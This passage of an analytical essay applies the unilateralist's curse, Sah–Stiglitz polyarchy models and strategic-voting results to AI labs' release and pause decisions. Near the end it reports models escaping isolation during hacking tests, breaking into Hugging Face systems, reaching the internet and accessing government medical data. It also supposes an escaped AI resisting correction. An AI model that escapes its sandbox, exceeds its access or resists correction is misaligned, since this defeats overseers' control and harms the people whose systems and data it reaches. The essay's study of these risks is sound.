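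They can also correct their own estimates. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong 2016) starts from a similar problem in auctions, where the winner may have paid too much because everyone else valued the item less, so a sensible bidder bids lower. Similarly, a lab's decision to release a model makes a difference only if the other six labs have all held back, so the lab should decide as if they have. If they held back on their own evidence, the odds are 59,000 to 1 that the model is harmful. In the bell-curve model, if initiatives are good as often as bad and their values vary about as much as the errors, each of two people should act only if their estimate is above 0.54. For four people, the threshold is 1.

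*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* argues that the curse does not affect every agent who can act alone, since rational ones would allow for it. But a lab can make this correction only if it knows why the others held back. If its rivals have not yet built such a model, their inaction is not evidence about the danger.

The remaining option is to keep one's opinion but let someone else decide. The group could follow existing law, hold a majority vote, or leave the decision to its tallest member. Even the last rule removes the bias towards action, because the tallest person is no more likely than anyone else to be the most optimistic. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to stop certain experiments on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, until they could settle the safety questions together. They kept to the agreement until a conference at Asilomar in 1975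 produced guidelines.

One objection is that much progress has come from people who ignored the majority. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, and most colleagues with the same access would probably have voted against it. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* defends unilateral action more generally. Bostrom and colleagues answer that we may remember the successes better than the failures, and that Ellsberg might have won a vote that included the public. They also suggest that the curse may have done some good in the past by offsetting excessive deference to authority.

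Their last reply is reasonable, but it makes the principle depend on whether the people in a given setting are already too cautious. That seems unlikely for AI labs, which earn money from releasing models, but it may well be true of staff deciding whether to report a danger at their own lab.

### One approval or two

Economists had studied the same trade-off without assuming that acting alone is usually a mistake. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz 1985; published in the *American Economic Review* in 1986) compared two ways of choosing projects. In a *polyarchy*, such as a market, a project goes ahead if either of two firms accepts it, while in a *hierarchy* two bureaus must both accept it.

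If two reviewers each independently accept a given project with probability p, a polyarchy, where either can accept it alone, accepts it with probability p(2 − p). A hierarchy, where both must approve, accepts it with probability p². The polyarchy therefore accepts more good projects and more bad ones. The difference, 2p(1 − p), is the probability that the reviewers disagree. The polyarchy is better if the projects they disagree on are worth accepting on average; otherwise the hierarchy is better.

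For example, suppose each reviewer accepts 80% of good projects and 10% of bad ones. The polyarchy then accepts 96% of the good projects and 19% of the bad ones, while the hierarchy accepts 64% and 1%. The reviewers disagree on 32% of good projects and 18% of bad ones. If good and bad projects are equally common, the hierarchy is better when the harm from a bad project is more than 1.8 times the benefit from a good one. If only one project in twenty is bad, the harm has to be more than about 34 times the benefit. Most new consumer products fall well below that level, but a model that could help someone cause an epidemic may not.

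These figures depend on reviewers behaving the same way under both arrangements, and Sah and Stiglitz show that they should not. A firm in a polyarchy knows that nobody will recheck what it accepts and that some of the projects it sees are another firm's rejects, so it should set a higher standard than a bureau would. A poor mix of projects favours the hierarchy if standards are fixed, but in one of their examples with adjusted standards, the polyarchy earns more whenever fewer than half of the projects are good. This result supports pluralism, but it relies on each firm bearing the losses from its own mistakes. A lab bears only a small part of the harm from an epidemic, so it has less reason to raise its standard.

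A polyarchy also needs no communication, because a firm can go ahead without telling anyone. A party that wants to veto a project has to tell the others, and they have to comply. This may be why a new field like AI starts out with the permissive rule.

Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, went on to study how many members of a committee should have to agree. Li and Hai (July 2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, asked the same question about panels of AI models. They collected 174,384 votes in which 28 models approved or rejected factual claims, solutions to maths problems, computer programs and answers to trick questions. They used half of the items to choose how many approvals each panel should require, and the other half to test the choice.

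Majority voting had an average loss of 60.25 on a scale that weights each kind of mistake by how serious it is. Choosing the number of approvals required to suit those weights, while assuming independent errors, reduced the loss to 52.50. Allowing for the measured correlations between errors reduced it further, to 50.77. Over four-fifths of the improvement therefore came from matching the rule to the seriousness of each mistake, which an organisation can do without knowing how correlated its judges' errors are.

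Li and Hai also found a problem with requiring everyone to agree. If models' errors are more strongly correlated on bad items than on good ones, unanimous approval can be weaker evidence of quality than a split vote, because the models may all have made the same mistake about a bad item. Unanimous approval of an AI model by labs that all use similar tests could be misleading for the same reason.

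### Voters who think about the rule

All these calculations for fixed voting rules assume that people vote according to their own evidence. In *Information Aggregation, Rationality, and the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (1996), David Austen-Smith and Jeffrey Banks showed that voting this way can be irrational even when everyone wants the same outcome. A vote changes the result only when the other votes leave it undecided, so a rational voter should consider what would be true in that case.

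Suppose all seven labs must approve a release, and one of them finds a warning sign. Its vote matters only if the other six approve. If those six vote honestly, the odds are still 59,000 to 1 that the model is safe, even counting the warning sign, so the lab should approve. But if every lab reasons this way, their approvals are no longer good evidence of safety.

In *Convicting the Innocent* (1998), Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer applied this reasoning to juries that must be unanimous to convict. They found that jurors who think the defendant is innocent will still sometimes vote to convict. If we apply their method to the seven labs, again assuming that a harmful release is 20 times as bad as blocking a safe one, a lab that finds a warning sign still approves the release about 32% of the time.

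| Rule | Harmful models released | Safe models blocked |
|---|---|---|
| All seven must agree, honest votes | 0.00001% | 52% |
| All seven must agree, strategic votes | 0.14% | 39% |
| Five of seven must agree, honest votes | 0.02% | 2.6% |

When labs vote strategically, requiring unanimity produces higher rates of both errors than requiring five approvals, a rule that gives no lab a reason to vote against its evidence. Adding labs makes unanimity worse still, and in a very large group the two error rates approach 0.29% and 48%. Feddersen and Pesendorfer concluded that a unanimity rule, which is supposed to protect the innocent, may lead juries to convict more innocent people than a less demanding rule would.

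Few officials do this calculation, but they may still ignore a doubt because six other bodies also have to approve, just as overlapping agencies rely on one another to be careful. Parties that share an aim can fix this fairly simply by showing each other their evidence before they vote, so that nobody has to guess it from the votes. Rival labs and rival states have reasons to hold evidence back, so a unanimity rule among them is more likely to suffer from this problem.

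### OpenAI's pause and its shelved model

In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had paused some training for two weeks, partly because early evidence suggested that its coming model, Astra, might have reached a "critical" level of hacking ability. OpenAI also put its largest planned training run on hold, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic had said a few days earlier that its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in its own 186-page report. Each lab decided on its own, and they reached different answers to a similar question.

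OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*. During this pause it also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, Beaumont (2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It was more persistent than earlier models, but OpenAI worried about unauthorised behaviour. OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

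Neither decision bound any other company. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, argues that OpenAI was probably right but should not have been the one to decide. Some users were already promising to switch to Anthropic. Google, SpaceXAI and Meta had strong reasons to release their own models quickly. In our example of seven labs, if one lab never approved a harmful model, the chance that at least one lab releases one would fall only from 52% to 47%.

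The comparison is not exact, since no rival could release GPT-6.1 Astra itself. OpenAI's decision may have prevented all of whatever harm that model would have done, but it could not stop a rival from releasing a different model with similar faults.

The labs are also competing, so this is not a pure case of the unilateralist's curse. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that on 12 September the heads of four leading labs endorsed a slower pace. But Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote that democracies could slow down only by as much as their lead over Chinese projects, or those projects would overtake them. For this reason, labs might carry on even if they shared all their evidence and agreed about the danger. A rule that bound everyone might solve that problem, but better judgment would not.

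An industry-wide pause requires every leading lab to join. Even if seven labs each independently recognised the need for one 90% of the time, all seven would do so only 48% of the time. Sam Altman of OpenAI had discussed a joint pause with staff, but agreement with rivals could be difficult (Siddiqui 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). The labs have mostly slowed down separately. Anthropic had paused some training by early September (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). At the end of November, it delayed the first stage of training its next model until at least January (Lotz 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*).

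National law could bind every lab in one country, but Bostrom and colleagues point out that this may only move the problem from labs to states. If each state decides for itself what to permit, the most optimistic state decides for everyone whenever the effects cross borders.

### Trial and error instead of a vote

A pluralist can reply that most decisions are reversible. Lindblom thought governments do best when they take small steps and correct their mistakes as they go. If someone can withdraw a bad model quickly, we may not need a vote beforehand, and we will learn something from the attempt that no committee could have told us.

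Suppose a safe model brings one unit of benefit a week for 50 weeks, and a harmful one does one unit of damage a week until its maker withdraws it. Seven labs could hold a majority vote on every release, but this takes four weeks. For each pair of one safe and one harmful model, voting loses about 4.1 units on average, nearly all of it from the delay. Letting any lab release a model on its own loses an average of 0.52 units per pair for each week it takes to withdraw a harmful model. Voting is therefore better only if the labs take more than about eight weeks to notice and withdraw harmful models.

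This is a strong reply for ordinary products. If a chatbot gives bad tax advice, users will complain and its maker can fix it. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* recommends a similar approach to regulation, in which governments agree on some safeguards now and strengthen them as they learn.

Even reversible mistakes cause problems. Bostrom and colleagues note that people waste resources undoing them, that harm may occur before anyone notices it, and that parties who disagree may keep undoing each other's work.

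OpenAI's experience shows the value and limits of trial and error. During internal hacking tests, its models got past the controls that isolated them and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then isolated its research systems more strictly and monitored them more closely, but in September another model got around OpenAI's safeguards and reached the internet. Outsiders can't learn from a company's errors unless they hear about them, and Jackson reports that OpenAI apparently took weeks to tell Australian officials that its agents had accessed government medical data.

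Trial and error stops working when nobody can undo the first serious mistake. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own computers, but it can't recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. Nobody can erase the knowledge of how to build a weapon. An AI system that had escaped human control might resist correction, and a large enough catastrophe would leave few people to apply the lesson.

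It also fails if new decisions come faster than the evidence about old ones. If a lab immediately uses a new model to build the next one, a hidden flaw could spread to the successor before anyone finds it. Amodei has proposed that the law make labs wait before they do this, at first for 60 to 90 days, according to InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026). Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait. If flaws typically take two months to show up, a 14-day wait will miss most of them, and the longer wait would catch many more.

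### The rules in force now

We can sort decisions about AI by whose agreement they currently require and whether anyone can reverse them.

| Decision | Who has to agree | Reversible? |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing a model's weights | One developer, in most countries | No |
| Publishing a dangerous method | Anyone who knows it | No |
| Releasing a model on a company's own service in the United States | The company | Mostly |
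| Releasing many public AI services in China | The company and the government | Mostly |
| Starting or continuing a training run | The company, in most countries | Partly, since it can stop but can't undo an escape |
| Giving a foreign institute access to an unreleased model | The developer, and sometimes in practice its government | Mostly |
| Pausing the whole industry voluntarily | Every leading lab | Yes, though a lost lead may not return |
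| Limiting AI by treaty | Every state that the treaty is to bind | Usually |
| Passing an EU law on AI | A qualified majority of member states and a majority of the European Parliament | Yes, slowly |

Only the last of these resembles the votes in Condorcet's theorem, and it sets general rules instead of judging particular models. In most of the others, one party can act or refuse alone. In August 2026, Siegler observed in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* that the labs had no formal agreement to slow down, though Demis Hassabis had proposed a standards body to test models across the industry.

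One actor can currently decide alone to do some of the things that are hardest to reverse, such as publishing model weights, while a voluntary pause, which is much easier to reverse, needs everyone's agreement. Given the harm a mistake could do in each case, nearly the opposite arrangement would make more sense. Irreversible actions could require approval from several independent bodies, any one of which could order a short delay.

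OpenAI already uses a rule like this internally. When its monitoring flags a likely serious security breach, staff are supposed to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. If any of seven bodies could trigger such a rule, and each raised a false alarm 10% of the time, it would delay 52% of safe releases. That might be acceptable if each delay lasted two weeks, but not if any of the seven could extend it indefinitely.
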